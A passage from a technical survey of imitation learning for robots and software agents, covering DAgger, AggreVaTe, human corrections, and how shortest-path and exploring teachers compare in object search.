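A training path can also start at the goal, which removes the need for a teacher. *Learning to Reach Goals via Diffusion* (Jain and Ravanbakhsh, 2024) illustrates this with a point that takes 50 random steps away from a goal on a plane. Reversing these steps always gives a path that ends at the goal, and each reversed step is the training label for the position where it begins.

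These paths wander, but the student learns from many of them and also receives the number of steps left as an input. When Jain and Ravanbakhsh set that number to one, the trained student headed straight for the goal from every position. A comparison student, which learned from its own attempts by treating places it had reached as goals, often took detours after the same amount of training.

Backward paths cover the area around the goal well but distant starting points poorly, unless something guides them outwards, because random walks spread slowly. A random walk of 50 steps typically ends only about seven step-lengths from where it began, and getting 100 step-lengths away typically takes 10,000 steps. The actions also have to be reversible. A robot can retrace its way down a corridor, but it has no action that reverses dropping a cup. For such cases, Jain and Ravanbakhsh propose working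 from recorded runs, either by replaying them in reverse order or by training a model to predict which state and action came before.

### Runs that fail on purpose

Recordings of collisions show states that good demonstrations avoid, but the actions in them are the wrong ones to copy, and they have no label giving the teacher's choice. A disturbed demonstration does have that label, because the noise changes the move that is carried out but not the teacher's choice that is recorded.

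Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, studied a wheeled robot that knows the direction and distance of its target and senses obstacles with a laser scanner. A student cloned from successful runs collided in 5 per cent of tests in the simulated environment where the researchers had collected the data, but in 31 per cent in one of the two other environments. The researchers then used offline reinforcement learning, which estimates from recordings how much reward will follow each action and favours actions with higher estimates. When trained this way on successful runs alone, the robot reached the target in 83.3 per cent of tests across the three environments and collided in 12.3 per cent. Simply adding the failed runs made both figures slightly worse, at 80.8 and 14.8 per cent, but the differences are within the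 variation between training runs.

Wang and colleagues address this by using the failures only to estimate expected reward. The estimate is lower near obstacles. The policy still copies actions only from successful runs, giving more weight to those with higher estimated reward. They report fewer collisions with no loss of success. Unlike plain cloning, the method needs a reward function that penalises collisions and rewards each bit of progress towards the target.

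## What happens when the teacher corrects the student's own path?

Noise injection relies on an estimate of where the student will go wrong. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, instead reveals this by letting the student act. The teacher labels every state the student reaches with the action the teacher would have taken there, and the student then retrains on these labels together with all the earlier ones.

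### The algorithm

DAgger works in rounds, numbered i = 1 to N:

1. Start with an empty dataset and any student.
2. In round i, form a mixed policy. At every step it follows the teacher with probability β_i and the current student otherwise.
3. Run the mixed policy for several episodes and record every state it visits.
4. Pair each state with the action the teacher would take there, no matter which of the two was in control, and add the pairs to the dataset.
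5. Train the next student on the whole dataset, as in ordinary cloning.
6. After the last round, keep the student that does best in validation.

The first round usually has β = 1, so it consists of ordinary demonstrations. In the simplest version, β is 0 in every later round, so the student has full control. Other versions lower β gradually, for example by halving it each round. The theory requires only that the average of β over all rounds shrinks towards zero. Early help from the teacher is useful because a poor first student may spend most of its time in places that later students never visit.

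Suppose a path on a large grid has 100 steps and the student errs on 1 per cent of them. After one departure it never finds its way back, although the run continues. It leaves the path in about 63 of 100 runs, and the average number of off-path states in a run is

$$100 - \frac{1 - 0.99^{100}}{0.01} \approx 36.6$$

A hundred student runs therefore give about 3,660 labelled off-path states. A teacher disturbed on 1 per cent of its steps would give only about 100 on open floor, because it returns to its path immediately. The student's runs also provide labels in the places where this particular student goes wrong. If it tends to miss one doorway, most of the labels come from the room it enters instead. Many of the labelled states can be nearly identical, though, because a robot that pushes against a wall for 60 steps produces the same label 60 times.

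### How much can one wrong action cost?

For a student trained this way, Ross and colleagues proved that

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uH\varepsilon$$

Here ε is the student's per-step error on the states the student visits, whereas the bound for cloning used the error on states the teacher visits. The new quantity, u, is the most that one wrong action can add to an episode's cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards.

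The proof compares a series of hypothetical episodes. The teacher drives the whole of the first. In the second, the student takes the first step and the teacher takes the rest. The student takes one more step in each later episode, until it drives all H steps. Two neighbouring episodes differ only in who acts at step t. The student drives up to that step in both, so they reach the same states, and the teacher drives afterwards in both. The expected cost therefore rises by at most uε_t from one episode to the next, where ε_t is the probability that the student errs at step t. The H increases add up to at most uHε.

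On open floor, a wrong move wastes at most two steps. If each step adds 1 to the loss, then u = 2, and a student that errs on 1 per cent of 100 steps loses at most 2 steps on average. The cloning bound, H²ε, allows a loss of 100. But the cloning bound uses the error rate on the teacher's states, and a cloned robot's error rate on its own states can be far above 1 per cent, because a robot stuck against a wall errs at every step it spends there.

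With a sparse goal, an episode's loss is 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds, so u lies between 0 and 1. It is near 0 if the teacher could still reach the goal in time after any of the student's mistakes, and 1 if a single mistake can make failure certain. On the narrow walkway u is 1, so the bound is Hε, the same as for cloning. A time limit can also raise u to 1, because a student with no spare time left fails if it wastes one more step. The bound is then pessimistic, since most mistakes may happen while there is still time to correct them.

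DAgger still has to find a student with a small ε. Each round tests the current student on states it reached itself, and the policy that best fits all the data so far becomes the next student. For suitable loss functions, the average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. So if one policy in the class can fit the teacher's labels on all the collected states, at least one student in the series must do nearly as well on its own states. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uH, assuming unlimited runs in each round. The theorem also assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have. Foster and colleagues showed that cloning can sometimes avoid the growth in error with distance without any corrections.

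### A racing kart and a platform game

Ross and colleagues first tried DAgger on *Super Tux Kart*, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A person supplied the steering labels. The student was a linear model that set the steering five times a second from an image of 25 by 19 pixels. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 labels.

As in Bagnell's racing example, extra laps of ordinary demonstrations did not help the cloned student, because the laps were all very similar. With DAgger, the student almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15. With SMILe, an earlier method that chooses at random among the policies from different rounds, the student still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

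In *Super Mario Bros.*, the teacher was a planner that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. The score was the average distance Mario covered before dying, finishing or running out of time, on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped from some distance away, so its demonstrations never showed what to do when Mario was right next to an obstacle.

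DAgger reached 2,980 units when the student had full control after the first round, and 3,030 when β, the teacher's share of control, halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that the teacher's occasional moves got Mario past obstacles where he was stuck, which made the data more varied. When β fell by only a tenth per round, the student learned more slowly and was still improving after 20 rounds. Even the best student covered only about 70 per cent of the average stage, which may be partly because it used simple linear classifiers and partly because the planner had information the student could not see.

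### Learning what each action costs

DAgger counts every disagreement with the teacher equally, whether it wastes a step or ends the episode. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) illustrates this problem using a car on a road along a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the teacher chooses to go straight, which is easy to predict, so a student could agree with the teacher most of the time by driving off the cliff at once.

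In AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), the student controls the agent until a randomly chosen step and tries some action there. The teacher then takes over for the rest of the episode, and the software records the total cost from the chosen step onwards. The student learns to pick actions with low recorded costs. Near the hole in the ten-by-ten grid, moving up would have the cost of a failed episode, while bumping into the wall in the starting corner would waste one step. The cloning loss gave these two mistakes equal weight.

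The guarantee no longer contains u, because its error term already measures the cost of the student's choices. But if the teacher has to finish each run to reveal a cost, 100 runs of 100 steps give only 100 examples, whereas DAgger gets 10,000 labels from them. Sparse goals can also be a problem. If only failure has a cost, every action that leaves the teacher enough time to reach the goal has a cost of 0, so the examples don't distinguish the right corridor from the wrong one. Giving each step a cost restores the difference.

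A very skilled teacher can make the recorded costs misleading. Ross and Bagnell describe a short, narrow road between two cliffs and a longer, safe one. The teacher can drive the narrow road, so the recorded cost of entering it is low. AggreVaTe may then send the student down it, even if no policy available to the student can stay on that road and the student could have reached the goal by the safe one.

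### When the teacher is a person

A planner can label thousands of states, but people find it hard to say what they would do while something else is in control. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, asked ten people to teach a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each person trained one student with 60 ordinary demonstrations. They trained another with 20 demonstrations and 40 of the student's own runs, which they watched at half speed and corrected with a mouse. The students trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60 per cent of the time, and those trained partly on corrections succeeded about 40 per cent of the time.

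To find out why, the researchers had five of the participants steer the robot and then label the same runs with the mouse. The correlation between what people did and what they later recommended was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for moving the arm in and out. The corrected runs also included odd positions that needed more complicated manoeuvres, so poor labels may not explain the whole difference.

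*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) gives the person control of the vehicle during corrections. The student drives until the person judges that it has entered a dangerous state. The person then takes the wheel, steers back to safety and presses a button to return control. Only the actions recorded while the person was driving are added to the training data. In ordinary DAgger with β at 0, the vehicle never carries out the person's commands, so the person can't see their effect. With a higher β, control switches at random and the steering can feel delayed.

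Kelly and colleagues had each student weave a real car between simulated stationary cars on a two-lane road. Every student started from the same 10,000 ordinary labels. In test drives of about a kilometre each, the cloned student left the road six times and collided once. The DAgger student left the road once and collided once, and the HG-DAgger student did neither. The researchers regard these numbers as too small to be conclusive. In simulation, where they tested more, HG-DAgger also learned faster and more steadily.

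HG-DAgger trained several networks together and used their disagreement as a measure of doubt. It set a danger threshold at the average doubt during the teacher's later takeovers. In simulation, the collision rate was about 12 times higher when the student started above this threshold than below it. This measure could eventually trigger handovers automatically, but until then HG-DAgger needs a person who can recognise danger and react in time.

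### Where should a correction begin?

By the time a person takes over, the mistake that caused the trouble may be several seconds old. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) describes software for a robot hand that keeps the last five seconds of the robot's state, so the operator can rewind it to a chosen moment and correct it from there. The steps before the takeover need to be treated separately from the correction. *RePO-VLA* (2026) warns against treating the steps that led to a failure as the teacher's actions, because a student that copies them learns to fail first and then recover.

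Vierling, Ramtoula and colleagues (2026), in *InfraVLA*, automated the choice of takeover point. Their simulated robot crosses a warehouse in which forklifts block up to two aisles. It sees through its own camera and four ceiling cameras, which show the blocked aisles before the robot gets there. After cloning a planner's demonstrations, the researchers ran the student from positions near the places where the best route depends on the forklifts. Their rule for each run was:

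- Find t_off, the first step at which the robot is more than 0.5 metres from the demonstrated path.
- Find t_on, the last earlier step at which it was within 0.05 metres of the path.
- Let the planner take over at a random step between the two and drive until the robot is again within 0.05 metres of the path.
- Keep only this return journey for training.

The cloned student reached the goal in 77.8 per cent of 72 tests and took the shortest route in 44.4 per cent. Training on just six recoveries, mixed with the original demonstrations of the key decisions, raised these figures to 100 and 91.7 per cent. The same amount of extra training without recoveries left success at 75.0 per cent, so the improvement came from the recoveries. In a separate test on combinations of blocked aisles absent from training, recoveries raised success from 33.3 to 88.9 per cent.

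Six examples are too few to cover the warehouse, and Vierling and colleagues have another explanation. The planner began every crossing to the opposite aisle with the same slight turn. The student had learned to cross whenever it was slightly turned, and it ignored the ceiling cameras. Recoveries include slight turns that don't lead to a crossing, which broke this link. The corrections taught the student to use the camera information it already had.

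Each result comes from a single training run in one warehouse. The researchers did not test the rule on their real robot because its few failures were wrong decisions at the start, which left little to recover from. They found that recoveries recorded from staged positions made the real robot perform worse, which suggests that corrections should start from states the student actually reaches.

### Recovering while following directions

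In tasks with written directions, a correct recovery can conflict with the instruction. For example, a robot told to walk straight needs to turn back if it has entered the wrong room. In *Nipping the Drift in the Bud*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that training on such corrections weakens the connection between words and actions. Their method returns the simulated robot to the furthest point on the route that it reached correctly, keeps its memory up to that point, and has a planner demonstrate the rest. They report significant improvements in success rate and SPL, with about a quarter as much training as standard DAgger pipelines. But the method also uses reinforcement learning on tasks the robot already completes, so returning to a good state may not account for the whole gain.

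Even so, DAgger has helped other navigation systems. Karim and colleagues chose labels that teach a robot to rejoin the route in its instructions after straying, even if a shorter way to the goal exists. The student has nearly full control at the start of a run and about 60 per cent at the end, and the planner steps in briefly when the robot strays or gets blocked. Success rose from 43.9 to 49.3 per cent. In *SimpleVLN* (2026), adding DAgger data to a large set of demonstrations raised success by 7.5 points to 65.4 per cent on one benchmark and by 8.1 points to 63.4 per cent on another. Removing DAgger data from the training of *VbotNav-0* (2026), which navigates indoors and outdoors, lowered success by 17 points. However, going back to a good state gives the student no practice in leaving a wrong room, so it helps only if the student learns to avoid the mistake.

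*DAgger Diffusion Navigation* (2025) reports the largest gain, with success rising from 21.0 to 83.3 per cent. In 59.3 per cent of episodes, the cloned student came close enough to the goal to succeed, but it usually failed to finish there. After DAgger, the gap between coming close and succeeding was only about 4 points, so much of the improvement came at the end of the route. Success fell as the teacher intervened more during training, to 63.8 per cent at the highest level tested. The lowest level led to somewhat longer paths, perhaps because the student had learned from more of its own detours.

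Corrections have helped with physical manipulation too. In *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026), three rounds of corrections raised a robot's success at folding clothes from 58 to 74, 82 and then 93 per cent. Success on this task also rose from 34 per cent with 30 hours of demonstrations to 84 per cent with 120, so some of the gain from corrections may come simply from having more data. The need for human help can fall quickly. In one task in *Recova* (2026), people had to take over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth.

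### Corrections for software agents

Fixing a bug in a large program is like searching for a distant place. A language-model agent reads files, runs commands and edits code over dozens of turns, and success usually depends on whether the final code passes a set of tests. An early mistake, such as settling on the wrong file, can spoil the work that follows.

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) let a student model begin each task and had a stronger model take over after a random number of turns, up to 30. They kept only runs that passed the tests and trained only on the teacher's turns. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, their larger student solved 36.0 per cent after training on 3,000 ordinary demonstrations. It solved 39.0 per cent after training on 961 corrected runs and 961 demonstrations,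 and 40.0 per cent when the demonstrations were increased to 2,000. When they also trained on the student's own turns, the result fell to 31.8 per cent, almost the same as before the extra training. This supports the warning about copying the steps before a correction.

The teacher finishes the whole task, so it reached many of the labelled states itself, and DAgger's guarantee doesn't apply. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original DAgger. At every turn, either the student or the teacher is chosen at random to act, and the teacher is chosen less often as training goes on. The teacher labels every turn. The paper compares this method with three others on 466 of the same problems, using students with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

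| Training method | Problems solved, 4 billion | Problems solved, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Student acts throughout, teacher guides every word | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Student and teacher alternate at random | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The last two methods differ by only about a dozen problems. The third uses AggreVaTe's order of control but not its costs. Li and colleagues also measured how much each smaller student's choices differed from the teacher's in situations the student had reached itself. With cloning, this difference shrank and then grew as training continued, while with both mixed methods it stayed low. Students left in charge throughout learned more slowly at first, probably because their early attempts did not reach useful situations, which is the problem β was meant to solve.

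### Where corrections fall short

The teacher has to be available during training and know what to do in situations it would never have got into itself. Good local advice can also leave a bad overall plan in place. Laskey and colleagues prove this with a student that can learn only "always left" or "always right". The best plan is to go left three times, but the first move sometimes slips to the right, after which the best plan is to go right twice. If the only starting demonstration contains such a slip, which happens a quarter of the time, the student sees one left and two rights and learns "always right". On each of the student's runs, the teacher then recommends left, right, right, so right keeps its majority however many corrections follow. More ordinary demonstrations would have fixed the mistake, and so would a student that could choose differently in different places.

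They found a similar pattern in 100 random grid worlds. Corrections helped a simple linear student, but a more flexible one did equally well with ordinary demonstrations. However, the robot's moves went astray 16 per cent of the time in these grids, so the ordinary demonstrations already contained many recoveries. If the moves had been reliable, corrections might have helped the flexible student too. A student trained with corrections can also overfit to its training buildings. *OVSegDT* (2025) reports that a DAgger student searching for objects was nearly perfect in familiar scenes but collided more than 50 times per episode in new ones.

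Corrections also can't close the imitation gap by themselves. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) raises this problem for robots that retrieve partly hidden objects, and it also arises in language models. *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026) finds that a teacher that has seen a worked solution favours words the student is very unlikely to produce, especially late in long answers.

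In the T-shaped maze, the planner's corrections teach the student what to do after it reaches the empty end, but not how to reach an end efficiently. The student now enters the wrong arm during training, and at the empty end the planner's label is to turn back. If the student can remember having seen that end, it learns to go straight to the other one. Before it reaches either end, though, it still has no information about where the goal is. After many rounds, about half the labels in each arm point outwards and half point back to the junction. A student that draws its actions from these probabilities wanders at random and needs 10² = 100 steps on average to reach an end. With the 5-step stem, and a 20-step walk to the other end half the time, the whole journey averages 115 steps, compared with 25 for the clone of the searching teacher.

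## Should the teacher take the shortest path or search for the goal?

In the T-shaped maze, the clone of a searching teacher always reached the goal, while the clone of a shortest-path teacher reached it half the time. Between 2022 and 2024, four studies compared the two kinds of teacher in simulated houses. Clones of searching teachers did better in three of them, twice by a factor of seven or more. In the fourth, clones of shortest-path teachers did better by about ten percentage points.

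### One task and three teachers

All four studies used object search in houses the robot had never seen. The robot usually has 500 steps to find a named kind of object, such as a bed. It has a camera and sometimes a sensor that gives its position relative to the start, but no map.

The shortest-path teacher is a planner that uses the true map to take the quickest route to the nearest object of the right kind.

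The frontier explorer builds its own map as it moves. A frontier is a boundary between the area it has seen and the area it hasn't, and the explorer keeps heading for frontiers until it detects the object. It then takes the shortest route to the object. It explores the same way whether the goal is a bed or a toilet.

The third teacher is a person hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who steers the robot from a web browser and sees only its camera view. This person doesn't know where the object is either, but does know, for example, that beds are usually in bedrooms.

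Only the planner uses the goal's hidden position. A student with a good enough memory could in principle reconstruct the explorer's map, because the explorer builds it from its own observations.

### People against a planner

In 2022, *Habitat-Web* compared human demonstrators with a shortest-path planner, using scans of real buildings. Human demonstrations averaged 243 steps and shortest paths averaged 67, so the researchers used 35,000 human demonstrations and 114,000 shortest paths to give each student about 8 million steps of data. In new buildings, the student trained on human demonstrations succeeded 31.6 per cent of the time, compared with 4.4 per cent for the one trained on shortest paths.

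The students picked up their teachers' habits. People saw about 68 per cent of the floor area during a demonstration, and their student saw 72 per cent. The planner saw about 33 per cent, and its student 31 per cent. In a sample of test episodes, the student of the human demonstrators peeked into rooms about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for the planner's student, and searched exhaustively 55 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent. The researchers concluded that "a shortest path is inimitable".

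The same pattern appeared in a harder task, in which the robot has to find an object, pick it up, and then find the place to put it. With objects in new positions, robots trained on human demonstrations succeeded 17.5 per cent of the time, and those trained on shortest paths succeeded 1.7 per cent of the time. In new buildings, the rates were 8.3 and 0.2 per cent.

A student trained on 70,000 human demonstrations still found the object in only 35.4 per cent of the object-search test episodes, while people found it in 93.7 per cent. The best reinforcement learning of the time did about the same as the student, at 34.6 per cent.

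### Adding an explorer

In 2023, Ramrakhya and colleagues repeated the comparison with all three teachers, using six kinds of object and a newer collection of 120 scanned homes called HM3D. Each student received about 12 million steps of demonstrations.

| Teacher | Demonstrations | Success in new houses | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 240,000 | 6.4% | 5.0% |
| Frontier explorer | 70,000 | 44.9% | 21.5% |
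| People | 77,000 | 64.1% | 27.1% |

Ramrakhya and colleagues attribute the planner's poor result to the imitation gap. This fits the planner's student's success rate of up to about 48 per cent in houses from the training set. A student that has copied thousands of routes through one house can learn where its beds are, which is information the planner already had, but this doesn't help in a new house. The other two students trained in the same houses and did much better in new ones, so overfitting to a small number of houses is a less likely explanation for the drop.

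The student trained on the explorer's demonstrations scored 19 points lower than the one trained on human demonstrations, although neither teacher knew where the object was. More explorer demonstrations didn't close the gap. Ramrakhya and colleagues tried between 10,000 and 150,000, and success stopped rising at about 70,000. They suspect that the explorer's routes don't show how to adapt the search to the target, for example by skipping the bathroom when looking for a sofa.

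Explorers are much cheaper, though. An explorer's demonstrations cost only computing time, whereas the 80,000 human demonstrations in *Habitat-Web* had cost about $50,000.

### Does the teacher still matter after reinforcement learning?

After cloning, a student can practise with rewards, which might make up for a poor teacher. Ramrakhya and colleagues tested this using a sparse reward.

This kind of training needs a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward to expect from each situation. Demonstrations can't train the critic properly, because they all succeed and would make it greatly overestimate the reward. An untrained critic has random settings, and its bad estimates damage the cloned policy. Ramrakhya and colleagues therefore froze the policy for the first 8 million steps while the critic learned, and then let the policy change gradually. Starting from a student trained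 on 20,000 human demonstrations, this raised success from 52.0 to 61.9 per cent. Training both networks from the start raised it only to 53.6 per cent.

After this training, the three students finished in the same order as before. But the human demonstrators' student had also started with the highest success rate, so reinforcement learning might only have preserved its lead. To check, the researchers repeated the training from earlier versions of the explorer's student and the human demonstrators' student. Both versions succeeded about 48 per cent of the time in training houses, the same as the planner's student at its best, and the explorer's student was slightly ahead of the human demonstrators' student in new houses. After reinforcement learning, success in new houses was 43.6 per cent for the planner's student, 51.3 per cent for the explorer's and 66.1 per cent for the human demonstrators'.

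The planner's student improved a lot in its training houses but much less in new ones. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour already earns rewards, which for this student was probably remembering where things were in those training houses.

Another test used only episodes that the clone of the human demonstrators had failed. In one such set, chosen to favour the planner's clone, reinforcement learning raised the success rate of the planner's clone from 5.2 to 34.8 per cent and that of the human demonstrators' clone from 0 to 57.2 per cent. In a similar set chosen to favour the explorer's clone, the explorer's clone rose from 26.3 to 43.0 per cent, and the human demonstrators' clone again rose from 0 to 57.2 per cent. Some of its original failures may have been bad luck, which would exaggerate its improvement, but it still overtook clones that started with higher success rates.

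Practice can replace some of the demonstrations. With 35,000 human demonstrations, the final success rate was 66.4 per cent, only 4 points lower than with all 77,000. The best student had learned to search, and most of its remaining failures had other causes. Of the 592 failures the researchers classified, only about 6 per cent came from going in circles or exploring badly. Errors in the dataset accounted for 36 per cent, missing an object in plain view or confusing it with something similar for 25 per cent, and failing to get to another floor for 21 per cent.

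### A clone of shortest paths that searches

Later in 2023, Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues reported the opposite result in *SPOC*. Their student learned object search from shortest paths alone and succeeded in 57.0 per cent of 200 new houses. When they replaced the shortest-path planner with a teacher that explores until it sees the object, success fell to 46.5 per cent. Reinforcement learning with a carefully designed reward reached 36.5 per cent, despite twice as many hours of training.

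The student used only camera images. It looked into rooms and turned back when it didn't find the object, although none of the demonstrations included searching. Ehsani and colleagues varied several parts of the training to find out what made this possible.

| What they varied | Success in object search |
|---|---|
| Number of houses, with 100,000 demonstrations in total | 100: 43.5%; 10,000: 57.0% |
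| Number of demonstrations | 1,000: 19.0%; 10,000: 39.0%; 100,000: 57.0% |
| Images in memory during training | 10: 34.0%; 50: 40.5%; 100: 55.0% |
| Network that processes the images | CLIP: 19.6%; DINOv2: 47.5%; SigLIP: 55.0% |
| Object detection | Student's own: 55.0%; perfect: 85.0% |

The last three rows come from a student that also learned three other tasks, which is why its standard result is 55.0 rather than 57.0 per cent.

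For the perfect-detection test, the simulator marked the target whenever it appeared in the camera image. Success rose by 30 points, so many of the student's failures had come from not recognising the object. With 863 kinds of object instead of 15, perfect detection raised success even more, from 33.7 to 83.9 per cent. The student in this second test had also learned other tasks, including visiting every room in a house, so it had seen some demonstrations of moving from room to room. These probably didn't matter much, because without perfect detection it did no better than the student that had learned object search alone.

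The ten-point advantage over the exploring teacher is less certain, because it is about two standard errors with 200 test episodes for each student. Ehsani and colleagues claim only that the exploring teacher gave no benefit.

### How can shortest paths teach a robot to search?

Every episode in the T-shaped maze starts in the stem, but the robots in Ehsani and colleagues' houses start in a random room. If the target is in another room, the planner starts by leaving. The student therefore sees how to leave a room that doesn't contain the target, which the maze's planner never demonstrates. Routes to distant objects also pass through other rooms without the target. From thousands of houses, a student could learn a general rule of going through a door when the object isn't in the room.

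The student needs more than such a rule to search well. It has only seen the planner leave rooms where the planner started or was passing through, so it has to generalise to leaving a room it entered by mistake. It also has to remember which rooms it has already tried, and a longer memory improved success. The student can't learn where to look in a new house from the planner's choice of door, except for general patterns such as ovens being in kitchens.

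In a small house, searching room by room may still be good enough. The generated houses had 4.5 rooms on average, and the student visited about half the rooms in each test, so it usually had to look in only two or three.

The same reasoning may explain why more houses helped. A student trained on 1,000 demonstrations in each of 100 houses can lower its training loss by memorising layouts. Memorising is harder when there are only ten demonstrations in each of 10,000 houses, and a rule that works everywhere is more useful. This explanation fits the results, but Ehsani and colleagues did not test it directly.

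### Changing the teacher and the training method together

*HM3D-OVON* (Yokoyama, Ramrakhya and colleagues, 2024) compared the two automatic teachers again, this time under four training methods. The study went back to scans of real homes, using 145 for training and 36 for testing, and covered 379 kinds of object. As in Ehsani and colleagues' work, the student received only camera images, processed with SigLIP, and had a memory of 100 steps.

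One of the methods was DAgger, which needs a teacher that can choose moves quickly during training. Earlier frontier explorers took about 250 milliseconds to choose a move, so the researchers wrote one that took about 1 millisecond. The table shows success in new houses for kinds of object the student had seen in training.

| Training method | Shortest-path teacher | Frontier explorer | Difference |
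|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.1% | 11.1% | +6.0 |
| DAgger | 13.4% | 18.1% | +4.7 |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 20.6% | 20.2% | −0.4 |
| DAgger, then reinforcement learning | 37.7% | 41.3% | +3.6 |

Switching from the planner to the explorer more than doubled the success rate of cloning, but changing the training method added more percentage points. DAgger added 8.3 points with the planner and 7.0 with the explorer, and reinforcement learning after DAgger added a further 24.3 and 23.2. A student corrected by the planner succeeded 13.4 per cent of the time, slightly more often than a student trained only on recordings of the explorer, which succeeded 11.1 per cent of the time. The planner's corrections include examples of leaving the wrong room, which are rare in its ordinary demonstrations.

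The benefits of a better teacher and of corrections are nearly additive. Starting from 5.1 per cent, gains of 6.0 and 8.3 points would give 19.4 per cent, and the student with both changes reached 18.1. If both changes mainly fixed the same problem, the second would have added much less. This fits the idea that the explorer mostly gives the student a strategy it can follow with its own information, and that DAgger mostly shows it how to recover from mistakes.

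The table gives mixed evidence on whether the teacher still matters after reinforcement learning. The explorer kept a small advantage when the student had started with DAgger but lost it when the student had started with cloning. Yokoyama and colleagues attribute the loss to the weak clones, which gave reinforcement learning a poor start. With a sparse reward, a student that succeeds in 5 or 11 per cent of episodes seldom gets any feedback. Ramrakhya and colleagues' students started with about 48 per cent success in their training houses, so differences in how they searched had more chance to affect what they learned next.

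Reinforcement learning without demonstrations reached 39.2 per cent with the same total amount of training, which is higher than the planner's best student and only 2.1 points lower than the explorer's best student. However, it received a reward for every bit of progress towards the object, which requires the true map during training. The students that started from demonstrations needed only the sparse reward.

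### Why the studies disagree

Ehsani and colleagues think the earlier studies used too few houses, but that can explain only part of the difference in results. Even with 100 houses, their clone of shortest paths succeeded 43.5 per cent of the time, while the one Ramrakhya and colleagues trained on a collection of 120 homes succeeded 6.4 per cent of the time.

Better vision and memory are a more plausible explanation, but they can't fully explain the difference. Replacing SigLIP with an older network cut Ehsani and colleagues' success rate to 19.6 per cent, and limiting the memory to ten images cut it to 34.0 per cent. Ramrakhya and colleagues' student had an older image network and a recurrent memory, which compresses everything it has seen into one set of numbers. But Yokoyama and colleagues used SigLIP and a 100-step memory, and their clone of shortest paths still reached only 5.1 per cent.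 The larger number of object types can't fully explain that low rate either, because Ehsani and colleagues' student reached 33.7 per cent with 863 types.

The houses are a better explanation. Yokoyama and colleagues point out that the generated houses have smaller floor plans and fewer obstacles than scans of real homes. A student that guesses wrong in one of them has only a few rooms left to try. In a larger home, a student without a search strategy can use up its 500 steps, and clutter gives it more chances to get stuck.

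The exploring teachers also differed from each other. Ehsani and colleagues' explorer went from room to room, and in each room it walked towards objects it hadn't seen until it had seen at least 75 per cent of them. It had to know where the unseen objects were, which a student with only a camera can't know, so this teacher created an imitation gap of its own. It also took long routes. Its student scored 27.9 per cent on a measure like SPL that counts steps instead of distance, compared with 46.2 per cent for the planner's student. A frontier explorer heads for places where its own map ends, which is easier for a student to work out.

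The design of the exploring teacher can explain why exploration lost in one study and won in the others. But clones of shortest paths also did much better in that study than in the others, and the houses seem the most likely cause, since the planners were similar. None of the four studies tried a frontier explorer in the generated houses or Ehsani and colleagues' explorer in the scanned ones, so it is uncertain how much each cause matters.

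### When the robot knows where the goal is

If shortest-path demonstrations fail mainly because the student lacks the goal's location, they should work better when the student has it. Song (2025), in *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize*, trained robots that received the direction and distance of their goal at every step. The robots had no map, so they still had to find their way around walls, but they didn't have to search for the goal.

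One student learned by cloning shortest paths between 2,000 start-goal pairs in each of four houses. Another, with the same policy network, trained on the same pairs by reinforcement learning. On these training pairs, the cloning student succeeded about 96 per cent of the time, and its SPL (success weighted by path length) was 13 points higher than the reinforcement-learning student's. On new pairs in the same houses, the reinforcement-learning student did better, succeeding 96.75 per cent of the time. It also did better in 14 new houses.

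Song then doubled the number of demonstrations. In both new settings, the clone almost caught up on SPL but remained well behind on success rate. Its SPL equalled its success rate, which means it took the shortest path whenever it reached the goal, since a detour would have lowered its SPL. It never recovered after straying, as expected of a student with no examples of recovery. The student trained by reinforcement learning had a lower SPL than success rate because it sometimes reached the goal after a detour.

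Song's explanation is instead that reinforcement learning can combine parts of many past attempts, including failed ones, into routes that no single attempt contained, whereas cloning only learns what successful routes have in common. But reinforcement learning also lets the student learn from its own mistakes, and the experiment doesn't separate these two benefits. Including a student trained with DAgger would have helped separate them, because it gets examples of recovery without learning from rewards. Both students also had the map's help, since the reward for progress in reinforcement learning came from the true map. When Song removed that reward, reinforcement learning failed completely.

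Some later systems combine shortest paths with corrections. *Synthetic vs. Real Training Data for Visual Navigation* (2025) uses a shortest-path planner but divides each path into subgoals between 0.5 and 3 metres apart. The student always has a nearby target, so it doesn't need the whole route. DAgger adds examples of recovery. *NavOL* (2026) trains a policy by imitation while the policy acts. Its success rate was 69.0 per cent, but only 43.9 per cent without the runs driven by the expert. More variety helped here too, as success rose from 57.8 per cent after training in one scene to 64.8 per cent after training in ten.

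*FloVerse* (2026) gives the student some of the planner's information instead. Its dataset pairs each of about 240,000 shortest paths with a floor plan that the student can use. When the goal is a set of coordinates, the student has almost everything the planner had. But when the goal is a kind of object, the floor plan shows where the rooms are, not which one contains the object.

### How systems in 2026 choose their demonstrations

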